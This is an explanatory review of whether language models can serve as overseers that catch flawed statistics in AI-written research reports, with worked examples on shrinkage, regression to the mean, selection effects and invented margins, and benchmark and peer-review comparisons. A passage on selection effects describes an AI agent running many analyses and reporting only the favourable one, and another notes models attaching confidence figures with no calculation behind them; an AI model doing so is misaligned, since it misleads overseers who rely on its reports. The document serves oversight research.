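# Can language models catch flawed statistics in polished automated reports?

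## What the tests ask and how they are scored

An automated research report presents an AI system's analysis of data, for example as a scientific paper or an evaluation of a government policy. The system may also have chosen the question and collected the data. Readers get prose, tables and a few charts, but usually not the code, the intermediate output or the attempts the system dropped. The overseer is whoever decides whether to trust the report. This can be a person, a language model (a system that reads and writes text, such as ChatGPT or Claude), or a person with a model's help.

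In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) give an example of the problem the overseer faces. The two economists had used AI to generate 1,000 papers on policies around the world, more than they could pay experts to review. They imagine that one of these papers reports using panel data (repeated measurements of the same places or people) downloaded from the US Census Bureau. It then reports a two-way fixed effects regression, which removes lasting differences between places and changes over time that all places share. The estimated effect of the policy is 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 2% of the time if the policy had no effect. Any of these statements could be false, and the paper could still read much the same.

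### Why checking is the bottleneck

Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as using limited human oversight well when training AI models to behave as intended. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills the work requires. Automated reports can raise both difficulties, because there are a great many of them and some contain analysis that their readers could not have done.

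*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes several proposed oversight methods. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge. In prover-verifier games, a strong model has to produce solutions that a weaker one can check. Some tests have weaker models judge stronger ones. The method closest to a statistical check is critique, in which a model writes out the flaws it sees to help the overseer decide better.

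Checking time is already short in scientific publishing. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites publishers' figures showing that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in a year, to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%. By comparison, publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, although invitations more than doubled, so the total number of reviews may not have fallen. These figures do not separate out AI's contribution, but AI very likely increases submissions. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that if a researcher produces *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays the same, each manuscript gets about 1/*k* as much checking.

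Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how a sensible reader chooses whether to ignore a paper, trust it or check it first. The reader uses the author's reputation to estimate the probability *ρ* that the paper is correct. Using a correct result gains *V*, using a wrong one loses *D*, and checking lowers the payoff by *c*. Ignoring the paper is therefore worth 0, trusting it is worth *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D*, and checking it first is worth *ρV* − *c*. Checking beats ignoring only when *ρ* is above *c/V*, and beats trusting only when *ρ* is below 1 − *c/D*.

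With *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, a reader whose cost of checking is 0.2 checks every paper with a reputation between 0.2 and 0.9. At a cost of 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75. At two-thirds it disappears, and beyond that the reader relies on the author's name alone. When papers become easier to write, the cost of checking rises, because readers must divide the same attention among more of them. If AI cuts the cost of checking faster than the cost of writing, more papers get checked, which is the case for using language models as overseers. But a language model may share the mistakes of the one that wrote the report, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence. The argument also relies on Kuhle's basic model, in which the checker never makes an error.

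The form of the report also makes checking harder. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that prose puts a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into a reading order, and that every reader has to rebuild the network before judging it. Readers can't rebuild the parts the author never wrote down, so what an overseer can catch depends heavily on what they get to see. In a text-only check, the overseer sees only the report. In a check against records, they also see the data, code, logs or earlier plans behind it. A text-only check of the census paper might reveal that the 15 points disagree with a table, but it cannot establish that the download took place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) uses a check against records. It tests tools that try to trace the numbers in papers by AI research agents back to recorded evidence, because a genuine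 number can still be attached to the wrong claim.

### Noticing, locating, explaining, rejecting

Suppose the regression table in the census paper shows an effect of 1.5 percentage points, but the summary gives it as 15. An overseer who remarks that the effect looks too large has noticed a problem. Locating the error means pointing to the sentence in the summary. Explaining it means saying that the figure in that sentence is ten times the one in the table. Rejecting the report because of the error means declining to rely on its conclusion.

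Studies often merge these four tasks, but an overseer can succeed at one and fail at the others. It can quote the faulty sentence but wrongly blame the sample size. It can also reject a flawed report over a flaw that does not exist, which counts as a success if only verdicts are scored. Recchia and colleagues observe that work on scalable oversight has mostly asked whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less often whether they found the real problem. They worry that a judge who is right for the wrong reason may not stay right on harder material.

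A review can also describe an error accurately and still recommend the paper. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tests for this by altering numbers in papers and measuring both whether the review quotes a wrong value and how far its score drops from the clean version's score. Counting quotes can overstate how many errors reviewers notice, since a reviewer can repeat a wrong number in its summary without suspecting anything. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, also separates finding errors from judging the paper. One part of the study counts the errors that model reviewers find, and another has a model act as editor and accept or reject the manuscript. An error doesn't always justify rejection, since a slip in a footnote may not affect the conclusion.

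### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of the real errors that the overseer finds. Precision is the share of its complaints that identify real errors, and the rest are false alarms. An overseer can get perfect recall by calling every report faulty, so *FinVerBench* (2026), a test built on financial statements, pairs recall with how often a model flags clean statements.

How likely a complaint is to be right also depends on the base rate, which is how common errors are. If an overseer with 90% recall checks 1,000 claims, of which 20 are flawed, it finds 18 of the flawed ones. If it also flags 5% of the 980 sound claims, it makes 49 false complaints. Only 18 of its 67 complaints, or 27%, are then right.

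In general, if *b* is the share of claims that are flawed, *r* the recall and *f* the share of sound claims that the overseer flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *b* alone changes, so that half of the claims are flawed, the same overseer's precision rises to 95%. A test full of errors can therefore make a model look much more precise than it would be on ordinary reports. In the original example, most of the overseer's flags are wrong, but it is still fairly reassuring when it doesn't flag a claim. Only 2 of the 933 claims it leaves alone are flawed, about 0.2%, compared with 2% of all claims.

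False complaints become a bigger problem when one complaint is enough to reject a whole report. Suppose the overseer wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it raises no complaint about a report with 50 sound claims is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Rejecting every report that drew a complaint would therefore throw out about 92% of sound reports of this length.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, run the same model *k* times and accept a mathematical proof only if every run accepts it. An extra run can flag new errors but can't remove earlier flags, so recall tends to rise with *k* and precision tends to fall.

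Measuring recall requires knowing which errors a text contains, so researchers often plant errors in it on purpose. Planted errors are not enough to measure precision, because the text may already have contained other mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) therefore measures recall with 90 planted mistakes, and precision with a hand check of all 316 complaints that a model made about 60 published papers.

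### How a model judge marks criticism

Overseers write their criticism as free text and can word the same objection in many ways. Most studies use a model judge, a second language model that compares each complaint with an answer key listing the known errors. Matching two descriptions is easier than finding the error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) counts a complaint only if it names the right section, figure, equation or table and the judge confirms that it describes the same error as the key. The judge does not assess whether the complaint is correct. Alharbi requires the location and nature of the error, with quoted evidence.

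*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) requires less of models, which only have to return excerpts from the paper they are checking. An excerpt counts as correct if it matches a passage affected by the planted error. The two match if either a model judge accepts them as a match or their similarity score is above 0.5. The score is calculated by dividing the number of word changes needed to turn one passage into the other by the length of the longer passage, then subtracting the result from 1. This measures only whether a model locates the error, so a model that highlights the right sentence for a bad reason gets full credit.

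Models used as judges differ in strictness, sometimes by a lot. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used two mid-2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to judge whether the tested models' complaints matched the reasons authors had given for withdrawing their papers. In one case, the complaint was about a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the authors' note mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. When the tested models read the papers as PDFs, the choice of judge changed the scores of four of the five models by 26 to 32 percentage points. Zhang and Abernethy counted a hit only when both judges agreed.

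Alharbi re-marked 63 of the judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 92% of them. This is encouraging, but the judge was also one of the two models under test, so it marked some of its own work. Human marking is imperfect too. When pairs of machine-learning researchers marked 285 answers for Xi and colleagues, they disagreed on 11%.

The score also depends on how many problems a model may list, since a list of ten is more likely to include the one error in the answer key than a list of three. Zhang and Abernethy therefore report a "hit rate at *k*", where *k* is the number of problems allowed (five in their tests). Xi and colleagues allow ten excerpts, ranked by importance, and limit their length because a model could otherwise catch every error by highlighting the entire paper.

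Making many complaints can lower a model's measured precision even when the complaints are valid. If the key lists one error and the model makes ten complaints, its measured precision cannot exceed 10%. Son and colleagues count every unmatched complaint as false because they consider errors outside their key very unlikely. Barkallah and colleagues treat unmatched complaints about research papers as an upper limit on false alarms, because their key contains only the errors that the papers' authors disclosed. That is the safer reading for any real paper, since nobody has a complete list of its mistakes.

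### What each kind of evidence can show

In a worked analysis, a researcher takes one type of flaw and determines what traces it leaves in a finished text. This can show that a text-only check must fail or that it could succeed, but not how often a given model succeeds. Comparisons with human peer reviewers show whether models raise the same points as experts on the same papers. Because experts also miss errors, their agreement with a model measures how closely it resembles them more than how accurate it is.

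Planted errors give the clearest measure of recall, though an artificial flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Audits of real papers avoid this problem and can also measure precision if people check each flaw the model reports, but they cannot count the errors that everybody missed.

Recomputation checks a statistic by calculating it again from other numbers in the report, and comparing the report with an earlier plan can reveal changes the report omits. Both methods give firm answers about the few things they cover. Checking an AI agent's code and logs can establish whether the reported numbers came from its analysis, but an agent can accurately report a badly chosen analysis.

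Experiments on wording change a report's prose but keep its statistics the same, which isolates the effect of polish on the overseer. Experiments on assisted judgment give a model's criticism to some overseers but not to others. These experiments test most directly whether finding more errors leads to better decisions about which reports to trust.

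## Four statistical flaws and what a reader can see of them

Suppose an AI system writes a report on a country's job-training centres. It ranks the centres by the share of trainees who find work within six months, recommends a coaching programme for the weak ones and attaches a margin of error to each figure. The report could contain misused shrinkage, wrong baselines, selection effects and invented confidence measures, and still sound competent. A careful reader can find some of these flaws with a calculator. Others are visible in the text, but only to a reader who knows the method, and a few can be found only in the data and code.

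### Shrinkage

Across all the centres, half of the trainees find work, but at one small centre 18 out of 25 (72%) did. That centre may be unusually good, or it may have had a lucky year, since luck affects rates more in small samples. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) re-analysed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had singled out hospitals with extreme rates. The pattern was consistent with chance, which makes rates vary more among small trusts than among large ones. Small units therefore tend to appear at both the top and bottom of a league table.

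Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each raw figure towards the average of its group:

estimate = group mean + *w* × (raw figure − group mean), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across units, and σ is the standard error of one unit's raw figure, the typical size of its chance error. A weight of 1 leaves the raw figure unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the group mean. In *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) give this formula with a separate σ for each unit and note that economists use shrinkage to estimate the quality of teachers, schools and hospitals.

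Let τ be 5 percentage points. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error with *n* trainees is about √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or 10 points for 25 trainees and 2.5 points for 400. The small centre gets *w* = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, so its 72% shrinks to 50 + 0.2 × 22 = 54.4%. A centre with the same 72% from 400 trainees gets *w* = 25 / (25 + 6.25) = 0.8, so its rate shrinks only to 67.6%.

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages (hits per official turn at bat) of 18 baseball players after 45 turns each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages cut the total squared error to less than a third and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Shrinkage makes a group of estimates better on average but can make individual ones worse, as it did for Roberto Clemente, who was already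 known as an exceptional hitter. He started at .400 and hit .346 afterwards, but his shrunk estimate was .290.

**One weight for all.** A report might read: "To correct for small samples, we applied a shrinkage factor of 0.5 to all centres." This moves both of the centres at 72% to 61%, which is too high for the small one and too low for the large one. Efron and Morris could use a single weight for the baseball players, about 0.21, only because each had batted 45 times. Their data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, came from 36 cities in El Salvador with very unequal samples, so each city needed its own weight. The city with the highest raw figure was 29% above its expected infection rate, but that figure was so noisy that it shrank to 3.5%, and the city fell to twelfth place. The second-highest figure shrank only from 21% to 19%.

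A reader needs to know how many cases are behind each figure and whether the weight changed with that number. If the report prints both raw and shrunk figures, the reader can calculate each unit's weight by dividing its distance from the group mean after shrinkage by its distance before. Using a single weight for all units never changes their order, so an adjusted ranking identical to the raw one is suspicious when sample sizes differ widely.

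**The wrong group mean.** Shrinking small centres' estimates towards the national average is a mistake if small centres differ from large ones for reasons other than chance. The report makes the method sound cautious by saying it was used "to avoid over-interpreting noise". If small centres truly average 40%, the small centre's estimate should be 40 + 0.2 × 32 = 46.4%, and the report's 54.4% is too favourable.

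Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, did something very similar in its public comparison of hospitals, as *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) describes. Raw 30-day death rates were higher at hospitals with few patients. Medicare's model assumed that the hospitals' own contributions to mortality all came from one distribution with one mean. It pulled the estimates for small hospitals most strongly towards that mean, because they had the least data, and their excess deaths then looked like the result of sicker patients. When the analysts let the mean depend on the number of patients, low volume was clearly associated with high mortality, and the model's predictions improved. They call the belief that shrinkage can do no harm an illusion.

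An overseer has to know the method to think of asking whether the units whose estimates are shrunk belong to the same group as the units that set the average. Answering the question requires results broken down by size, which some reports include but many leave in the underlying data.

**Shrinking twice.** The sentence "We entered the adjusted centre scores into a second-stage multilevel model" is harder to fault because multilevel models are standard practice. But these models shrink their inputs. If the scores were already shrunk, the weight on the small centre's own result falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and its 72% becomes 50.9%.

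Plant breeders know the problem well because they often analyse field trials in two stages. According to *From family trials to genomic mate allocation*, a review of sugarcane breeding, the first stage typically passes on unshrunk means and a measure of their precision. *Haplotype stacking to improve stability of stripe rust resistance in wheat* started from scores that a model had already shrunk, and undid the shrinkage by dividing each score by its reliability, which corresponds to *w*. In the training example, dividing the small centre's 4.4-point lead by 0.2 recovers the original 22 points. The wheat researchers could only approximate the reliability because their first model did not supply the standard error they needed. *Towards a sweetpotato genomic-enabled breeding* instead refitted the first-stage model without shrinkage.

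A reader can expose this flaw by asking exactly what went into the second model. A report may use the word "adjusted" without giving that information, in which case it is only in the code.

**Keeping the old interval.** Before shrinkage, the small centre's 95% interval was 72% ± 19.6 points (1.96 × 10). A report might keep that half-width after shrinkage and give "an adjusted rate of 54.4% (±19.6 points)". But shrinkage also changes the uncertainty. If the centres' true rates follow a normal distribution, the correct half-width is 1.96 × √*w* × σ, or 8.8 points, so the reported interval is more than twice as wide as it should be.

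The opposite error is to multiply σ by *w* instead of √*w*, which gives ±3.9 points and ignores the bias that shrinkage introduces. Under the same normal assumption, the interval would contain the true rate only about 62% of the time. Even the correct formula depends on that assumption. Armstrong and colleagues prove that when it fails, intervals labelled 95% can cover the truth as little as 74% of the time, and that the possible shortfall grows with more shrinkage. Their own intervals are designed to avoid this, but their coverage is guaranteed only on average across units, not for any particular unit.

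This flaw is often visible in the text. A reader who knows the formula and has the sample sizes can check whether the widths changed and by how much.

### Baselines

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. Suppose the report continues, "Our classifier predicts which trainees will drop out with 94% accuracy." If 5% of trainees drop out, a program that always predicts "stays" is right 95% of the time, so it is more accurate than the classifier.

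The classifier may still be useful. Among 1,000 trainees, 50 of whom drop out, 94% accuracy means 940 correct predictions. The classifier could have found 30 of the 50 drop-outs and wrongly flagged 40 of the other trainees, which might help a centre that can offer coaching. It could also have found none of the drop-outs and wrongly flagged 10 others. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so a sound report also gives recall and precision, next to the score of the trivial method. If the report leaves out that score, an overseer can still work it out from the share of drop-outs, which may appear only in a table of sample characteristics pages away from the claim.

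Accuracy is misleading in the same way when used to measure overseers. The overseer with 90% recall in the earlier example is right about 949 of its 1,000 claims, while one that never flags a claim would be right about 980.

Many reports use an earlier period as the baseline, which fails predictably when somebody chose the units because they had done badly. Suppose a report says, "The 20 weakest centres received coaching, and their average placement rate rose from 28% to 46% within a year." Part of a very bad result is usually bad luck, which doesn't repeat, and the shrinkage formula forecasts how much of the bad result will disappear. If each centre had 25 trainees and its true rate stayed the same, a centre at 28% should have a rate of 50 − 0.2 × 22 = 45.6% the following year. Nearly all of the improvement would have happened without coaching. With 400 trainees per centre, the forecast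 is only 32.4%, and a rise to 46% would need some other explanation.

This is regression to the mean, and Efron and Morris's baseball table shows it clearly. The eight players with the best starts all did worse over the rest of the season, and the eight with the worst starts all did better, going from an average of .206 to .264. A coach who had given those bottom eight new bats in April could have claimed that the bats raised their averages by more than a quarter. Stanford's course notes *Regression to the mean* give the shrinkage formula using the same baseball example.

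The remedy is a control group picked by the same rule, ideally by drawing lots among the weak centres to decide which get coaching first. An overseer should ask what happened to equally weak centres that received no coaching. The text usually contains a warning sign, such as the word "weakest", "high-risk" or "underperforming", but only a reader who knows about regression to the mean will recognise it. Measuring how much of the gain is regression requires the sample sizes and the true spread between centres, or data on the centres left out. Small centres need the most care because they are the most likely to rank at the bottom by chance, and their results tend to rebound the most.

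### Selection effects

"Among women over 50, coaching raised employment by 6 points (*p* = 0.02)." This sentence is accurate, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many other groups the system looked at.

At the usual 5% level, a test of an effect that doesn't exist comes out "significant" one time in twenty. For 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one such result is

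1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

The chance of at least one *p*-value of 0.02 or lower is 33%. So the sentence about women over 50 is decent evidence if it reports the only test, and close to worthless if it reports the best of twenty. The wording can be identical in both cases. The 64% figure assumes independent tests, and overlapping subgroups usually lower it somewhat.

Correct practice is to report every test and use a stricter significance threshold. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result is significant only if its *p*-value is 0.0025 or lower. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even when the tests are not independent.

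Besides testing many subgroups, a system can try several outcomes, ways of handling extreme values or sets of control variables, and report only the version that worked. An AI agent can do this hundreds of times with little effort and no intention to deceive, if its instructions favor a clear finding. The overseer should ask how many analyses the system ran and what rule picked the ones in the report. The text can only hint at unreported analyses, for example through an oddly specific subgroup or a result for one group with no mention of the others. The count is in the logs, or in a pre-analysis plan, where researchers list their tests before they see the data.

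**Survivorship.** A selection effect can also arise before any analysis starts, when some cases are missing from the data. "Of the trainees who completed the course, 75% found work" may describe a course that 200 people started and 120 finished, 90 of whom found jobs. If none of the 80 who left early found work, the rate among all starters would be 45%. If all 80 left because they had found jobs, it would be 85%. The 75% is correct for those who finished, but it is of little use for predicting whether a new trainee will find work.

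A reader needs to know how many people started and what happened to those who left. Words such as "completed", "remaining" and "active" show where to check. If the text gives the number of starters, a reader can work out the two extremes as above. To narrow the range between them, someone has to trace the people who left.

**Associations created by the selection rule.** Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a training centre. Half have work experience, half have a degree, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 250 people. The centre admits anyone with at least one of the two. Among those admitted, half of those with experience have a degree, while everyone without experience has one, because they needed it to get in. A report could correctly state that trainees without work experience are twice as likely to hold a degree, even though the admission rule alone produced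 that difference.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and it is one of the problems in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of whether language models fall for statistical pitfalls in causal inference. Its datasets for this paradox have three yes-or-no variables, one of which is a collider, meaning a variable that the other two both influence, as admission is here. For full credit, a model has to identify the collider, state the assumption that the other two variables are independent, propose a valid correction and conclude that they have no true association. One accepted correction is inverse probability weighting, which counts a case more heavily the less likely it was to be selected. This would not correct the training report, because applicants with neither a degree nor experience had no chance of admission and weighting cannot account for people missing from the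 data. The overseer would need the records of rejected applicants. According to the paper, models are especially prone to this error because they rely on the summaries and correlations they are given without asking how the cases were selected.

### Invented confidence

The small centre returns in the report's summary: "The centre placed 72% of its trainees (±3 points)." The usual approximation for the 95% margin around a proportion *p* from *n* cases is

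1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 25) = 0.176,

or about ±18 points. (The standard error here is 9 points instead of the earlier 10 because the formula now uses the centre's own rate, not the group's 50%.) The approximation is rough for so few cases, but a more careful method, the Wilson interval, gives 52% to 86%, which is almost as wide. A margin of ±3 points would take about 860 trainees.

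Shrinkage can narrow an interval, but it can't justify reporting 72% with a margin of ±3 points. It would produce a margin that small only if the true spread between centres were about 1.5 points, and the estimate would then have shrunk to about 50.5%. The margin is also wrong if the 72% describes only those 25 trainees, because there is then no sampling error and the margin should be zero. The overseer need only ask which formula and sample size gave the margin, and for a simple proportion the text is enough to refute it. GRIM and statcheck, two tools that check published statistics for internal consistency, use the same kind of arithmetic.

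Stated probabilities are harder to check. A language model can write "confidence: 93%" whether or not a calculation lies behind it. To test such a label, a reader has to collect many earlier statements that carried it and count how many proved right. If a well-calibrated system attaches 90% confidence to each of 50 findings, about 45 should hold up. If only 35 do, the label should have been nearer 70%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each finding really had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, 35 or fewer would hold up less than once in 10,000 tries.

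With five findings, of which three hold up, the same calculation gives 8%, which is weak evidence. A single statement can't be well or badly calibrated, so when a report contains only one, such as "We are 90% confident that coaching works", the overseer has to check the records for how often the system's earlier 90% statements were right. The text can show that no procedure produced the number, but not whether the number is reliable.

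A system can also be perfectly calibrated without helping the reader tell right findings from wrong ones. This happens if it gives every finding a 70% chance of being right and 70% of them are right.

### How much statistics the models know

Most of these questions occur only to someone who has learned some statistics. Language models do well on statistics exam questions. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 22,000 textbook and course problems and more than 84,000 proof tasks from statistics journals, and tests models on a sample of 1,000 textbook problems and 900 proof tasks. In the revised results, which include models from 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 91% on the textbook problems, and several others come close.

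Models do less well on the proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leads with 62%, and falls to 51% when it has to work out every intermediate result. Few overseers will need to prove a theorem, but one failure that Lu and colleagues analyse is much like checking a report's arithmetic and forgetting its assumptions. The task was to construct a probability distribution that matched certain observed data and also satisfied the null hypothesis. The model set up the match but never showed that the distribution satisfied the null hypothesis.

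The published results also contain an error of the kind a text-only check should catch. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro averages 89.65 on graduate problems and 82.92 on undergraduate ones, but its overall average is listed as 90.66. A weighted average of two numbers can't be higher than both, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The rows for the other models are consistent.

Scores depend heavily on the form of the test. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, and the scores ranged from 55% to 78%. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 both scored about 14 points lower than on the StatEval textbook problems. Part of the gap probably comes from the format, since a third of the questions required reading an image and a few on one exam depended on the answer to an earlier question that the model never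 saw. The researchers marked a model wrong when it declined to answer because it recognised that it lacked the information. That is reasonable for an exam, but an overseer ought to decline to judge when it has only half of the evidence.

McGee and colleagues also happened to find two mistakes in the official answer key of a high-school exam when they reviewed by hand every question that at most one model had answered correctly. The models were only answering the exam questions, but their near-unanimous disagreement with the key helped people locate its errors.

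Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *StatABench*, report a lower figure, 68.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 404 questions. When two older models both answered a candidate question correctly, the researchers rewrote it, and generally kept it only if at least one of the two then failed. This guards against models that have memorised public questions, but because of this selection, the 68.6% does not measure how often GPT-5.1 answers ordinary statistics questions correctly. The results by topic also need care. Only 11 questions concern confidence intervals, so the 18-point gap there between DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B is a difference of two questions.

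Every model tested in StatABench did worse at choosing a statistical procedure, running it on data and interpreting the output than at answering conceptual questions about statistics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best on the conceptual questions, but its score also dropped substantially on the practical ones. Zhu and colleagues examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 failed and Qwen2.5-72B solved. They attributed 74% of the failures to statistical errors, such as picking the wrong test or misreading a *p*-value, and the rest to software problems.

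Solving a problem is also a different skill from finding errors in someone else's solution. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had people mark small models' answers to 50 statistics questions, then had three of those models mark the same answers. The human markers gave a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek 4.4 out of 5, the highest score of the three, but it was the worst judge.

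One of its verdicts shows that a judge can go wrong even when given the right answer. In the problem, a gambler starts with $50, wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 50/200, or 25%. The solution under review used an unsuitable method and got about 5%. The judge had the correct solution in its instructions but still gave 3.5 out of 5 for correctness and called the work mostly right. It objected to a supposed mistake in the starting values and missed the errors that mattered. In the terms used for overseers, it noticed a problem, explained it wrongly and failed to reject the answer.

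These judges are much smaller than the leading models, and larger ones very likely do better. The study still gives reason not to treat exam scores as detection rates. StatEval, StatABench and the exams in *Beyond Accuracy* all give the model a question to answer. The overseer of a report has to notice, without being asked, that a phrase like "the 20 weakest centres" somewhere in thirty fluent pages raises a statistical question.

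### What shows in the text

A model can apply its knowledge of statistics only to what the report shows. Even if it knows the Bonferroni correction, it can't count tests that the report leaves out, and it can't tell from a well-formed sentence that the number in it came from the wrong experiment. The table sorts the flaws by the trace they leave and by what an overseer needs to confirm them.

| Flaw | Visible sign | Evidence needed |
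|---|---|---|
| One shrinkage weight for all units | Same ranking before and after, despite unequal samples | Text, if it gives raw figures, shrunk figures and sample sizes |
| Wrong group mean | Small and large units share one average | Knowledge of the method, and results by unit size |
| Shrinking twice | "Adjusted" scores enter a second model | Usually the code |
| Old interval after shrinkage | Widths don't change when the estimates do | Text and knowledge of the formula |
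| Accuracy below a trivial method | High accuracy on a rare outcome | Text, if it gives the share of each outcome; otherwise the data |
| Regression to the mean | Units picked for poor results, with no control group | Knowledge of the method to suspect it; data on untreated units to measure it |
| Unreported analyses | A lone, oddly specific finding | Logs or an earlier plan |
| Survivorship | "Completed", "remaining", "active" | Number of starters, and what happened to those who left |
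| Association created by selection | A pattern found only among admitted or chosen cases | Knowledge of the method, and data on the excluded cases |
| Impossible margin of error | Margin too narrow for the sample | Text |
| Poor calibration | Percentages with no stated procedure | A record of earlier statements and how they turned out |

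## Models and human peer reviewers on the same papers

A model that misses half of the flaws in a report may still do better than the usual alternative, a human expert with a few hours to spare. Researchers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, measured what such experts find by planting errors in papers and counting how many the journal's own reviewers reported.

### What human reviewers find

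Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a trial with 607 reviewers. Over the study period, the researchers sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (29% to 33%). Not all reviewers replied, and between 418 and 522 took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found only about half of its major errors.

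Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment. If doctors can steer healthier patients into one group, the control group is no longer a fair baseline. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject them. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

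These counts may understate what the reviewers saw. Greenhalgh, a professor who had been a reviewer in one of the *BMJ*'s error-spotting tests, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that a busy reviewer who finds a fatal flaw will write a quick paragraph to "hole the paper below the waterline" and stop. The researchers never asked for a fuller list. This is a fair objection to the counts for reviewers who rejected the papers. But Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject them reported even fewer errors. Those reviewers had no fatal flaw to stop at, so most of them had probably missed the problems.

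The trial was designed mainly to test reviewer training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or a control group. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group, though the gain was small. It had disappeared when the researchers tested the reviewers again six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes open peer review. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled 10 studies of reviewer training and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

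Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. That was the right verdict for every paper in the trial, since all of them were badly flawed. Without a sound paper for comparison, nobody can tell whether the training made reviewers more accurate or only harsher.

Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 30% of the major errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The real figure is lower, because reviewers tend to catch the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. Still, a model that replaces the whole panel has to beat the panel's combined figure, which is higher than the single-reviewer average.

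### Fifteen models on the same test

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint that repeated the test with 15 language models. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in the Russian science magazine N+1, reports that the models found between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, against about 27% for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. The models' average time per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

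The Polish technology site Geekweek reports in *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* that Opus 5.5 scored 96%, and 99% on a set of newer papers. The 96% is the better comparison with the human score of 27%, since the 607 reviewers saw only the older papers. The human score is slightly below the 29–33% that Schroter and colleagues found for major errors, perhaps because the 27% also includes minor errors.

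Schroter and colleagues described their planted errors in print in 2008, so the description may have been in a model's training data. To rule out memorisation, Rust's team assembled a second set of manuscripts from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. If memorisation had produced the high scores, they should have dropped on the new papers. Opus 5.5 did slightly better on them, so memorisation very likely doesn't explain its scores.

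The types of error in the new set are still those of 2008, so one advantage remains. Гоменюк mentions, as examples of what the models can point out, how a trial assesses and validates the effect of the treatment, biased assignment to groups, and ethical approval. These are standard checks for a clinical trial, and a reader can make them from the text. A missing ethics statement is also not a statistical flaw, so the overall percentage is not a detection rate for bad statistics alone. Doing well on this list is good evidence that a model can apply a familiar checklist thoroughly, but weaker evidence that it would notice an unusual flaw, such as a league table that shrinks small hospitals' results towards the wrong average.

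Small differences between the models mean little, because the three original papers contain 42 planted errors in total and each one accounts for 2.4 percentage points.

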